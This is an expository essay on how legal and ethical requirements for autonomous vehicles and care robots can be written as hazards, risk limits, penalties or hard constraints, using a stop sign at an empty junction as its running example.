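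Menon and Alexander (2017), in *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed that developers express an ethical aim as a "risk profile", a statement of which risks they will reduce first. They then break the profile down into requirements on the design and justify the result in a safety case. One version of their later paper, in which Menon and Alexander describe ten profiles, contains examples such as these:

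| Developers' aim | Risks they reduce first | Possible design choice | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have fewer accidents of any kind | The most likely ones | A steadier driving style | The car occasionally misses an object |
| Have fewer fatal accidents | The most severe ones | More sensitive object detection | More unnecessary braking |
| Avoid injuring a child | Those that fall on children | Detecting and avoiding children ahead of adults | Some protection for adults |
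| Prevent remote hijacking | Those caused by security flaws | A component with better security updates | Some accuracy in diagnosing faults |

These aims can be self-interested. Menon and Alexander attribute several of them to fear of bad publicity or higher insurance costs, and they want the public to see such motives along with the design choices that follow. People can hardly consent to a risk without knowing that developers chose to impose it.

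The third row shows how the translation can go wrong. Menon and Alexander suggest that developers might favour children over adults when a collision is unavoidable. That design would be unlawful under Germany's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics such as age, even though its ethical aim is sympathetic. Menon and Alexander guard against this by requiring developers to show that a vehicle's ethics comply with the legal, social and ethical norms of the place where it will operate, but that requirement is itself a constraint on design.

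None of the ten profiles expresses a duty like "always stop at stop signs" either, because a profile ranks risks and an empty junction has none to rank. The 2017 paper also notes that ALARP takes no account of benefits outside safety. If rolling through stop signs did prevent rear-end collisions, a developer applying ALARP alone would have a reason to permit it, and could not count obeying the law as a benefit of stopping. The developer would have to rule out rolling as illegal before comparing risks.

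The revised version of the later paper puts the steps in a suitable order. In the second of its seven phases, developers identify the norms that apply. In the third, they choose risk profiles and requirements, and they repeat this phase if the two don't match. The remaining phases cover building, checking, monitoring and retiring the vehicle. Menon and Alexander left a worked case study for later, so their method is supported by reasoning, but there is no record yet of how it performs on a real vehicle.

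### Turning a hazard into a constraint by negating it

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) appears to remove the distinction between hazards and constraints. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, developed it in 2004 to find dangers that arise when parts of a system interact badly, even when no part has failed. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of STPA alongside ISO 26262 on a fully automated car at Continental, the German car-parts company.

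The analysts begin by listing possible accidents and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram showing which parts of the system give commands and which return information. For each command, they ask what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong moment, or stops it too soon or too late. Any case that leads to a hazard is an "unsafe control action". They rewrite each of these as a safety constraint, using "must" or "shall", and finally look for ways the unsafe action could occur. At Continental, analysts identified 24 possible accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios.

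One hazard was loss of steering control. Under ISO 26262, the engineers rated it S3 for severity and E3 for exposure to motorway driving. They rated it C3 for controllability, as they did every hazardous event, because a fully automated car has no driver to take over. The three ratings add up to 9, so they assigned ASIL C to the goal that the car must not lose steering control on a motorway.

In the STPA, one unsafe control action was that the planning computer gives the motion controller no valid path while the car is travelling too fast on a motorway. The corresponding constraint was that the computer must always provide a valid path on a motorway. One possible cause of this action was faulty communication with a remote server, so a further constraint was that the computer must receive correct data from the server without delay.

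The engineers used one hazard to derive a safety goal, with an integrity level, and a set of constraints. A hazard and a constraint can seem to differ only in wording. For example, "the car enters the junction without stopping" is a hazard, and the matching constraint is that the car must not do so.

STPA gives this objection some support. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to an accident under worst-case conditions, so an analyst would have to imagine somebody on the crossing and couldn't dismiss rolling stops just because one junction was empty. Analysts also choose which losses to list at the start. If they list breaking traffic law as a loss, a constraint against rolling stops follows directly, without assuming a pedestrian is present.

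But the wording doesn't specify when the engineers may drop the constraint. If they adopted it to prevent injuries and later build sensors that detect every pedestrian, they can rewrite the unsafe action as "the car does not stop *when somebody is near*", and the corresponding constraint then permits rolling through empty junctions. If they adopted the constraint because the law requires it, better sensors would not justify the change.

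The two kinds of constraint also differ in how strictly engineers can apply them. No computer will always provide a valid path, so the engineers at Continental have to decide how much effort to put into preventing failures and how much failure to tolerate. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues acknowledge that STPA includes no risk analysis and recommend using it with the ISO 26262 ratings. The requirement to "always" provide a valid path then becomes a target with a tolerated failure rate. By contrast, a company can comply fully with a rule against deliberately programming a car to roll through stop signs, because the rule covers only what its engineers write.

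The objection is right that the two forms can be worded the same way, but they still differ in engineering practice. One can tell which form a team is using by asking what evidence would persuade it to relax the requirement. If injury statistics would be enough, the team is treating the requirement as a hazard, even if it is written with "must".

### The case for the hazard route, and Johnsen and colleagues' criticism

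Treating a requirement as a hazard has practical advantages. Car makers and their suppliers already work to ISO 26262, so when a duty enters the process as a hazard, engineers take responsibility for it and include it in the test plan. The ratings help them focus on the hazards where injuries are most likely or most serious. Reviewers can also trace a requirement on a single component back through its safety goal to the loss it is meant to prevent. Stolte and colleagues kept the old row numbers when they discarded rows, so that people could compare successive versions of their analysis.

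The process also reveals requirements that nobody expected. Before the lorry project began, its experts underestimated how much work the control logic and the operator's display would need. The analysis found that the lorry could enter moving traffic if the display showed the wrong operating mode, so the display needed to meet ASIL A. A rule that the lorry must stay on the hard shoulder would have been correct, but it would not have revealed this requirement on its own.

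Johnsen and colleagues do not dispute this. Their criticism concerns the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, on which the process depends. They argue that functional safety standards give detailed guidance on avoiding unreasonable risks but little on avoiding unreasonable judgements of risk. People misjudge risk in predictable ways. In a survey that Johnsen and colleagues cite, 90% of drivers thought they were better than average. In an experiment, most people preferred a 9 in 100 chance of winning to a 1 in 10 chance. People also tend to overrate dangers that come easily to mind and to defer to the rest of their group.

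The lorry analysis supports some of this. Its severity and controllability ratings were based entirely on expert opinion, and data supported only a few of the exposure ratings. Stolte and colleagues warn that relying on experts alone could lead a team to miss scenarios and build an unsafe system. Their experts worked in group meetings until everyone accepted the result, whereas Johnsen and colleagues recommend collecting judgements independently, so that individual errors tend to cancel out. As the stop-sign example showed, changing two ratings by a few points can reduce an ASIL C to no integrity level.

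Johnsen and colleagues also question whether engineers should ever declare a number of deaths acceptable. They contrast functional safety with Vision Zero, a road-safety policy under which no death or serious injury is acceptable, because lives cannot be exchanged for benefits to society. They concede that regulators could not certify products on that basis, since no product would pass. As a compromise, they propose keeping the existing requirements and also requiring developers to state the remaining risk, explain why they cannot reduce it further, for instance because of cost or a lack of better methods, and plan to keep reducing it.

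A defender of the hazard route could reply that constraints come from people with the same biases. One bias Johnsen and colleagues list is that people react more strongly to harm caused by acting than to equal harm caused by failing to act. A committee with that bias might ban speeding in the motorway example and hardly notice the extra injuries that the lawful design causes. Hazard analysis at least puts the judgement in writing, so anyone who disagrees with a C3 rating can look up the reason for it and argue. The reply is weaker in practice because most companies don't publish their analyses, so outsiders rarely get the chance.

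Johnsen and colleagues want to improve risk assessment rather than replace it. They think expert judgement, adjusted towards public opinion, is probably the best method available. Their extra requirement would fit easily into the existing process as one more column in the hazard table. Developers would have to explain why they had accepted an ASIL A instead of an ASIL C, which is an improvement for pedestrians.

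It would not help with the stop sign at an empty junction, where no risk of injury remains for the developers to justify. Johnsen and colleagues describe another error that fits this case more closely, in which people faced with a difficult question often answer an easier one without noticing. An engineer who enters S0 for the empty junction has correctly judged that rolling through it will hurt no one, but has not answered the legal question of whether the car may do so.

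## Writing a requirement as a constraint on permitted designs and behaviour

An engineer can write the duty to stop at an empty junction directly, as a limit on what the car may do. Koopman and Widen want safety engineering to include such limits. They argue that some legal and ethical limits are hard to express as hazards, and that a few may even reduce a system's net benefit. A process that only lowers risk gives engineers no reason to accept a limit that makes the system less safe overall, so Koopman and Widen propose redefining safety.

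### Safety as a set of constraints

Many of the incidents that motivated their proposal involved no crash. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of driverless taxis interfering with emergency crews, though nobody could show definitively that any of these cases had harmed anyone.

Engineers could add each kind of interference to a hazard analysis, as with the taxi in the narrow street. Koopman and Widen think that analysing every hazard a car creates for the traffic and services around it is usually beyond a design team's scope and resources. They consider it more practical to write rules for the car's behaviour. For example, one rule might require a car to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates. Another might require a robotaxi to avoid a road where a robotaxi has just got stuck. Engineers can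 write either rule without estimating how many patients a delay would kill.

Their proposed definitions change the vocabulary of the ISO standards as follows:

| Term | Proposed definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Any adverse outcome, including injury, damage to property, the environment or the system itself, and negative effects on society | ISO 26262 counts only harm to people |
| Risk | The probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders | A pattern can count even if each loss in it is minor |
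| Safety constraint | Any limit that stakeholders require, whether on the system's risk or on something else about it | The limit need not concern risk |
| Acceptable | Meeting every safety constraint, as shown by a safety case | Low risk alone is not enough |

Under these definitions, sufficiently low risk is one constraint among several. A company might have to show that its car presents no unreasonable risk, causes less total harm than human drivers and stops at every stop sign. If the car missed some stop signs, a good collision record would not make it acceptable. The reference to patterns also covers a system that reduces deaths overall but kills more emergency workers at crash scenes, a pattern that no single crash would reveal.

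The proposed "safety constraint" is broader than the constraints described so far because it includes upper limits on risk. A company could therefore adopt the new terms, list only upper limits on injury, and keep selling cars that roll through stop signs. The definitions prevent this only if someone insists on a constraint that requires the cars to obey the law.

It is also unclear who that somebody would be. A fire chief, a cycling group and a taxi company are all stakeholders. If each could impose constraints, there might be no design that satisfied them all. If the manufacturer decided which constraints to accept, it could choose the ones it already met. Koopman and Widen require the safety case to cover a "comprehensive set" of constraints, but they don't say how to tell when a set is comprehensive. They present the definitions as the start of a discussion.

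They answer the objection that engineers could interpret the existing terms more generously. They argue that companies that want to comply cheaply will choose the narrowest interpretation available, and that a standard should not depend on outside guidance for its meaning. The S0 rating for the empty junction supports their argument, since an engineer can reach it by following ISO 26262 in good faith.

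### Limits on actions, designs and development

The rule about fire engines limits individual actions, so the car's software can apply it on the road. The bans on using personal traits and on concentrating tests in poor districts limit the design and its development, so checking them requires other kinds of evidence.

To check the ban on using personal traits, engineers would need to test the car's behaviour as well as look for code that uses a person's age. A planner that works from camera images can detect that a child is smaller than an adult, and it may have learned to treat the two differently. Engineers could test for this with, for instance, pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in the age of the person on the crossing.

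An auditor checking a constraint on how companies distribute their tests needs records from the whole programme, because no individual drive through a district breaks it. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the fire department's 74 reports came from the area around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco. The district is also one of the busiest in the United States for emergency calls, so robotaxis would meet more fire engines there even if companies spread their tests evenly. To tell whether companies tested too much there, an auditor would need the test miles for each district.

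### From a norm to a rule that software can check

Requirements such as "respect the patient's wishes" and "obey stop signs" are too general for a computer to check. Beverley Townsend and her colleagues introduced SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules in 2022 as a way to make such requirements specific. Each rule has a trigger and a duty, and may have a deadline and exceptions that start with "unless".

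De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, describe how to write requirements as rules. The people writing the rules choose the principles that matter in a particular setting and compare them with what the machine can do. Where a principle applies to something the machine can do, they write a basic rule. They then review the rule with experts and stakeholders, adding an exception or another rule for each new concern, until nobody raises any more.

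For the stop sign, the result might be:

```
when ApproachStopLine and stopSignPresent
then HaltBeforeLine within 10 seconds
unless officerWavingOn in which case FollowOfficer
```

Capitalised words name events, which happen at a moment. The others name measures, which the system can look up, such as whether a police officer is waving the car on. Defining these terms is much of the work of writing the rule. `ApproachStopLine` could mean that the car comes within ten metres of the line with no other vehicle in between, so that waiting in a queue doesn't use up the ten seconds. `HaltBeforeLine` has to mean that the wheels stop turning while the whole car is behind the line. A car that rolls across at 9 km/h never produces that event, so it breaks the rule even if the junction is empty.

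A company that wanted rolling stops would have to add "unless junctionClear in which case SlowToWalkingPace". A lawyer reading the rules would notice that line at once. In the hazard table, the same decision appeared as a severity rating of zero, which looked like a technical judgement.

For a care robot that brings a patient her tablets, a rule might be:

```
when MedicationDue then OfferMedication within 10 minutes
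unless patientHasDeclined in which case RecordRefusal
unless medicineIsCritical in which case InformNurse
```

The order of the exceptions matters because, in the version that De Sanctis and colleagues use, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. The robot therefore informs the nurse only when the patient has declined a critical medicine. Swapping the last two lines would make the robot record refusals only for critical medicines, and call the nurse for every critical medicine instead of offering it.

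### Checking the rules against one another

Lawyers, doctors and engineers may each write sensible rules that do not work together. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that looks for such problems. The tool translates the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for a sequence of events that meets certain conditions. If no such sequence exists, the solver produces a proof, which the tool uses to highlight the clauses responsible.

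| Problem | What the solver looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A situation in which a rule applies but the system cannot obey all the rules | One rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it for 40 |
| Redundancy | A way to break one rule while obeying the rest; if there is none, the rule adds nothing | "Open within 30 minutes" is unnecessary if other rules already guarantee 20 |
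| Excessive restriction | A way for the system to do its job while obeying every rule | A robot must call for help within 10 minutes of a patient's fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it can't stay for 30 |
| Insufficiency | A way to do something bad while obeying every rule | A robot that follows the medicine rule above can still give the tablets by force |

The last example shows why one rule is rarely enough. The medicine rule specifies what the robot should do after a refusal, but it doesn't forbid holding the patient's arm. Somebody has to describe forced medication to the tool as a concern, see that the rule allows it, and add a prohibition.

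Some conflicts depend on timing. Suppose one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for help, and another requires it to keep them closed for 30 minutes after a certain request. If the request comes five minutes after the call, the robot can obey both rules by opening the curtains in the last five minutes. If the request comes ten minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the robot has no time left to open them. A person reading the two rules could easily miss this conflict. The tool doesn't search for every kind of timing conflict, so finding none does not prove that there are none.

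Feng and colleagues tried the tool on 233 rules from nine projects, including care robots, a hospital triage system and a car that gives priority to emergency vehicles. The people who wrote the rules included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist as well as engineers. They had already reviewed the rules by hand. In under a minute per project, the tool still found 20 conflicts, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 cases of insufficiency that the writers agreed were real. (These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62.)

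More than half of the problems were gaps. For the car that gives priority to emergency vehicles, the rule-writers started with 19 rules and added 20 more. The trial had no comparison group, and the rule-writers were co-authors of the study, although they worked separately from the people who developed the tool. The tool finds a gap only if somebody has thought of and described the bad outcome.

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on a network of body sensors that detects medical emergencies. A patient can switch from full to partial monitoring at any time. The tool found that if she does so while the system is tracking her outdoors, one rule forbids the tracking and another requires it to continue, so the software has no permitted next step.

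Silva Junior and colleagues suggest sorting such cases into "hard ethics", such as safety and certification, which is not negotiable, and "soft ethics", such as autonomy, privacy and fairness, which people may balance according to context. This division is doubtful, because some requirements it classes as soft may not be open to balancing. German law requires, without exception, that people of every age be given equal weight, which is a matter of fairness, and a patient who withdraws consent to monitoring would probably not expect the system to weigh that decision against other considerations.

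### What a logic of obligation found in a set of driving rules

Engineers usually verify automated vehicles with temporal logic, which describes what happens at some point or always, but it is poorly suited to expressing duties. If an engineer writes "the car must stay in its lane" as a necessary truth, it follows that the car does stay in its lane. Once the car leaves the lane, that conclusion contradicts the facts. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the logic gives no guidance on what the car should do next. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can describe a car that breaks one duty and acquires another, such as getting back into its lane.

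*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) applies a deontic logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules proposed by Intel's Mobileye division. Mobileye claimed that there would be no accidents if every car followed the rules. They are separate from traffic law but use similar language, such as "do not cut in recklessly".

In this logic, the analyst draws a tree of possible futures and gives each one a value. An action is optimal if no other available action beats it whatever the other drivers do. The car has a duty to bring about whatever holds in every future that its optimal actions leave open. If the values reflected only injuries, the car would have no duty to stop at an empty junction, since stopping and rolling through would be equally good. An analyst who wants that duty has to assign values that also reflect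 respect for the law.

Two of the six RSS rules were too vague to translate. One requires cars to "be careful" where visibility is limited, and the other requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The other four caused less obvious problems. For example, the natural translation of "do not hit someone from behind" requires a car to avoid a collision even when it no longer can, through no fault of its own. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the rule to a duty not to bring about such a collision when the car has an alternative. Engineers can design for that duty, but it no longer applies once the collision is unavoidable, so somebody still has to investigate how the car got into that situation.

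Read literally, the rule that right of way is "given, not taken" would let all the cars at a junction wait forever, so the researchers added a duty on the cars as a group to let one of them go. Their first translation of the rule also gave a car sliding into a junction on a wet road the absurd duty to make everyone else give way, because the car could not help proceeding.

Their most serious finding was that RSS allows a car to knowingly help cause an accident between two others, because it holds a car responsible only for collisions in which it would take part. For instance, the car could brake repeatedly until the driver behind brakes hard and a third car runs into that driver. This example doesn't quite fit the logic, in which a car brings about a result only if its action guarantees it, since repeated braking only makes a crash more likely. But the gap in RSS is real and can be seen without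 the logic.

### Enforcing rules while the system runs

Checking happens before release, whereas enforcement happens while the system operates. An early design for enforcement was the "ethical governor" that the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for armed military robots in the late 2000s. It sat between the part of the robot that proposed an action and the weapons that would carry it out. It compared each proposed use of lethal force with constraints taken from the laws of war and the robot's orders, and blocked any use that broke a prohibition.

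A filter of this kind suits prohibitions better than duties to act, because blocking every bad option may leave the machine doing nothing. A taxi in front of an ambulance, for example, needs to move out of the way. De Sanctis and colleagues built an enforcer that can also order the machine to act. They designed it for a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre with their exercises and diet.

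The enforcer is a separate layer of software around the robot. A monitoring component turns sensor data into the conditions that appear in the rules, such as "the user is not exercising". A second component works out which rules apply and what duties follow. A third turns those duties into tasks, which override anything the robot had planned. Staff can change the rules without rewriting the robot's main program because the two are separate.

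The researchers wrote nine rules and interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC methods, revising the rules after each interview. They then generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the enforcer produced the duty the rules required in every case. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in 76 milliseconds, so that delay would probably be tolerable on the road too. The time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but was still about 15 milliseconds for a rule set the size of the expanded one for the emergency-vehicle car.

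These results show that the software applies its rules correctly when it receives correct information. The researchers fed the conditions in directly, bypassing the robot's cameras and microphones. They demonstrated only the exercise rule on the actual humanoid robot, and that version did not yet implement time limits. The 750 tests also could not reveal a bad rule, because the expected answers came from the same rules.

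### Vague terms, missing exceptions and uncertain perception

The exercise rule shows how hard it is to get the exceptions right. If a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If she has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages her instead, and if it has already encouraged her, it asks what she wants to do. If the exercise has also caused her a physical problem, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

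Since each exception depends on the earlier ones, the robot alerts the nurse only if the patient has done too few repetitions and has already received encouragement. Under these rules, the robot would show the next exercise to a patient who finishes all her repetitions and then feels unwell. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would respond proportionately and not mistake a lack of motivation for an injury. They add that the robot's main program should deal with severe problems. That division may be reasonable, but a nurse who read only the rules could easily expect them to cover the patient who feels unwell.

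Vague terms cause a different problem, because software needs a definite test for whether they apply. One of the care robot's rules applies when a room is "too warm", which the programmers defined as 26 degrees Celsius or above. Few people would object to that threshold, but defining a legal term such as "reckless" is much harder. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated the ban on reckless lane changes by using a single symbol for "a reckless cut-in", so their formula forbids such manoeuvres without specifying which ones count as reckless. Engineers would have to add distances and speeds, and a court might later disagree with their figures.

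*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the "semantic gap" as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification contains. The paper gives three causes: the environment is too complex to describe completely, the system is complex and changes over time, and the system takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgement. A human driver who learns to "stop at stop signs" knows without being told that the rule doesn't apply to a sign lying in a ditch or on the back of a lorry.

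The body-sensor project's consent requirement, as written in plain words, limits monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised, but the accompanying formula forbids the use of an unauthorised sensor only when the patient's consent status is "full". The formula alone therefore does not limit monitoring of a patient who has given partial consent, and her protection depends on other rules in the set.

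Burton and colleagues describe two further gaps with the same causes. A "responsibility gap" arises when people helped to cause an accident but had too little control to deserve blame for it. A "liability gap" arises when injured people cannot get compensation from anyone. Written constraints may help a little with responsibility, because people can identify who wrote an exception for rolling stops and when. They help less if the car misreads a sign and nobody knew it would.

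Developers can narrow the semantic gap by reducing what the system does. They can confine a car to motorways in good weather, or to a few mapped streets, where they can list most of the situations it will meet. This makes the rules more complete but the car less useful, as Burton and colleagues acknowledge.

Even a complete set of rules depends on sensor data. Burton and colleagues imagine a car whose software gives an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives a 26% probability that the object is a pedestrian and 67% that it is a road sign. If a rule begins "when pedestrianAhead" and the engineers count anything above 50% as a pedestrian, the duty to give way applies in the first frame but not in the second.

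Engineers can lower the threshold to 20%, so that the duty applies in both frames, or keep the duty in force for a second or two after the last detection. Either change would cause more unnecessary braking. To choose the threshold, engineers have to weigh the harm from missed pedestrians against that from false alarms, even though the rule itself allows no such weighing.

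## What each form does to the optimiser

Engineers can write the duty to stop at stop signs into a car's planning software as a limit on estimated risk, a penalty in the objective function or a hard constraint. All three may produce the same full stop at a quiet junction, but the car's behaviour will differ between them once a queue builds up behind it or its sensors improve.

### The stop sign in three formulas

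The penalty and the constraint have the same form as in the motorway example, but x is now a path the planner is considering, and J(x) is the total delay in seconds that it causes for everyone waiting. A breach, v(x) = 1, means crossing the line without stopping. The risk limit uses p(x), the estimated probability that the car hits somebody.

| Form | Problem the planner solves |
|---|---|
| Risk limit | Minimise J(x) subject to p(x) ≤ p_max |
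| Penalty | Minimise J(x) + λ·v(x) |
| Hard constraint | Minimise J(x) subject to v(x) = 0 |

In this example with invented numbers, rolling through instead of stopping saves one car 2.5 seconds. If nine cars are waiting behind it, all ten get through 2.5 seconds sooner, which saves 25 seconds in total. Suppose the engineers set the penalty λ at 10 seconds. A lone car stops, because the penalty is greater than the 2.5 seconds it would save. A car at the head of the queue rolls through, because the 25 seconds saved are greater than the penalty. The car therefore breaks the law only when enough cars are waiting behind it.

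A larger penalty would make the second car stop too. With λ at 26, the planner no longer rolls when nine cars are waiting behind, but it still rolls when there are ten, because rolling then saves 27.5 seconds. Only a penalty above the largest possible saving reproduces the constraint, so the engineers have to know that saving in advance. They also have to revisit the penalty whenever someone adds a benefit to the objective function, such as fuel saved or rear-end collisions avoided.

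Whether a car may roll under the risk limit depends on its sensors and not on the queue. Suppose the engineers allow a risk of 1 in 100 million per crossing. An older car that estimates its risk of hitting someone at 1 in 20 million has to stop. A newer car with better sensors estimates the risk at 1 in 500 million, so it may roll where the limit used to forbid it. Because rolling always saves time, it rolls at every junction where the estimate is that low. The risk also adds up over a fleet. If the newer cars make 10 million such crossings a day, they will hit somebody about once every 50 days.

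| Situation | Risk limit | Penalty of 10 seconds | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old sensors, nobody behind | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Old sensors, nine cars behind | Stops | Rolls | Stops |
| New sensors, nobody behind | Rolls | Stops | Stops |
| New sensors, nine cars behind | Rolls | Rolls | Stops |

The planner with the penalty rolls through the stop sign even with old sensors because its objective function counts only time. A real planner would add a term for collision risk, which would make it more careful, but a long enough queue could still make it roll through. Under the constraint, the car stops in all four situations, and ten people each lose 2.5 seconds even when the junction is empty.

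### The price of tightening a constraint

In optimisation theory, the Lagrange multiplier is a standard measure of how much a constraint worsens the best achievable result. Suppose the engineers allow a fixed number of rolls in every 1,000 crossings instead of banning them. A roll saves 2.5 seconds at the 900 crossings where nobody is waiting behind, 15 seconds at the 90 where five cars are waiting, and 25 seconds at the 10 where nine cars are waiting.

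With an allowance of 50 rolls, the optimiser uses 10 on the longest queues and 40 on the middle group. Cutting the allowance to 49 would lose one saving of 15 seconds. The multiplier, which is the loss from tightening the constraint by one unit, is therefore 15 seconds per roll. It would be 2.5 seconds with an allowance of 500 and 25 seconds with an allowance of 5.

In general, the optimiser solves

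min over x, max over λ ≥ 0, of J(x) + λ·(g(x) − d)

where g(x) is the number of rolls and d is the allowance. This looks like the penalty formula, but the engineers choose d and the mathematics determines λ. With an ordinary penalty, they choose λ and have to wait and see how many rolls result.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) plots the best performance a system can achieve against how much it is allowed to breach the constraint. The Lagrange multiplier is the slope of this curve. Tightening the limit slightly loses a lot of performance where the curve is steep but very little where it is flat, so engineers have little excuse for leaving the limit loose on the flat part.

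The multiplier also explains why the penalty had to be so large. The last roll that a complete ban removes is worth 25 seconds, so a penalty above 25 seconds removes every roll. But no penalty reliably produces exactly 50 rolls. At 14 seconds the car rolls 100 times, and at 16 it rolls 10 times. At exactly 15, rolling and stopping score equally well at the 90 middle crossings, so the formula doesn't determine which the car does.

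### Constraints when the car is unsure

If a branch covers most of a sign and the software estimates a 2% probability that the sign is a stop sign, driving on has a 2% probability of being a breach. The hard constraint doesn't specify what the planner should do in that case.

One option is to apply the constraint to every possibility that has any probability at all, which engineers call a robust constraint. The car would then have to stop wherever it couldn't completely rule out a stop sign, which might be nearly every junction. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) considers the same option for avoiding human drivers, whose next moves are uncertain, and adopts a chance constraint instead. A chance constraint caps the probability of a breach:

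Pr(v(x) = 1) ≤ ε

If ε is 1%, the car stops at the hidden sign. If ε is 5%, it may drive on.

Recent work on motion planning mostly uses chance constraints to avoid collisions. *U-OBCA* (2026) requires the distance between the car and each obstacle to stay above a minimum with probability at least 1 − α. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) caps the probability of hitting any obstacle, but applies the cap separately at each moment of the plan. A cap of 1 in 1,000 at each of 30 moments could allow a total collision probability of almost 3%, so how strict a cap is depends on the period it covers.

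These probabilities are hard to calculate. *U-OBCA* has no explicit formula for them, so it approximates the chance constraint with ordinary constraints that a computer can solve quickly. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) enlarges each obstacle by a margin that depends on the uncertainty about its position and the required level of safety. A pedestrian located to within 20 centimetres might get a narrow margin, while one the car can barely detect might get a wide margin. The planner then treats the enlarged shape as a solid object. This appears in the code as a hard constraint, although whoever set the margin had already accepted a certain risk.

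For collisions, a chance constraint is therefore almost the same as the risk limit p(x) ≤ p_max. Better sensors shrink the margins, so previously forbidden paths become available.

Whether the car with new sensors may roll through a stop sign depends on which event the engineers cap. If they cap the probability of hitting someone, it may roll. If they cap the probability of crossing a stop line without stopping, better sensors make the car comply more reliably, because once it has identified the sign with high confidence, rolling is almost certainly a breach. This second cap still tolerates errors, as a risk target does, but it doesn't permit the car to roll deliberately through a sign it has recognised.

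That protection can fail if the cap applies to an average over many crossings. Suppose a fleet may miss one stop in 1,000, but camera errors make it miss only one in 5,000. The optimiser can use the remaining four breaches in every 5,000 crossings for deliberate rolls where the queues are longest. A British company might argue that the Automated Vehicles Act's tolerance for infractions covers these rolls. Engineers can prevent them by applying the cap to each decision separately, or by banning deliberate rolls outright and reserving the allowance for perception errors.

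A chance constraint also depends on accurate probabilities. If the software assigns some signs a 1% probability of being stop signs, but 10% of them are, the car breaks the law ten times as often as its engineers think. The earlier example of the pedestrian in two similar video frames suggests that such estimates can be poor.

### Costs as consequentialism, constraints as deontology

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) compared optimising a cost function to consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, and applying a constraint to deontology, which judges an act by whether it follows a rule. They concluded that an automated car needs both a cost function and constraints.

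Their first example has no ethical content. A car follows a planned path, and its controller minimises

J = C₁·Σ e(i)² + C₂·Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

where e is the distance from the path and δ is the steering angle. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from the path. Engineers could add injuries to the same sum, with weights that express how much each kind matters.

Gerdes and Thornton doubt that a single sum could contain all of a car's ethics. They cite the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that minimises harm by choosing to hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Programming cars this way would discourage people from wearing helmets. The car would also need to recognise the helmet and predict the injuries, which requires much more detail than its sensors provide. Gerdes and Thornton therefore suggest constraints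 against colliding with people and vehicles, which only require the car to classify what is in front of it.

Simulations compared the two forms using a car whose lane was blocked by an obstacle. When the lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, blocking the traffic behind it. When crossing the centre line had a low cost, as it might in a passing zone, the car went round on the left if no traffic was coming. Where passing would be too dangerous, it could use the shoulder. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, later tested such choices on a real vehicle at a double yellow line.

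Gerdes and Thornton suggest treating collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic laws as costs. They point out that human drivers roll through four-way stops, exceed speed limits by a few miles per hour and cross double yellow lines to pass parked vans. Automated cars that rigidly obeyed every law might slow traffic and annoy people. Gerdes and Thornton admit that programming a car to bend the law systematically is "somewhat unsettling".

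Their evidence describes how people drive, which doesn't settle what the law permits a manufacturer to program. The rolling-stop recall suggests that regulators can treat a habit differently once a company has written it into software. The parked van is a better argument for costs than the rolling stop, because a car that never crosses the line may be stuck for an hour, while a car that always stops loses a few seconds. Engineers could reasonably treat the rule about crossing the line as a cost and the rule about stopping as a constraint.

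### Why very large weights behave badly

Gerdes and Thornton explain that keeping everything in one cost function and giving the important items enormous weights works only up to a point. When one cost is many orders of magnitude larger than the others, the problem can become "poorly conditioned", meaning that tiny changes in its inputs cause large changes in its solution. The controller may then change its commands rapidly or take extreme actions.

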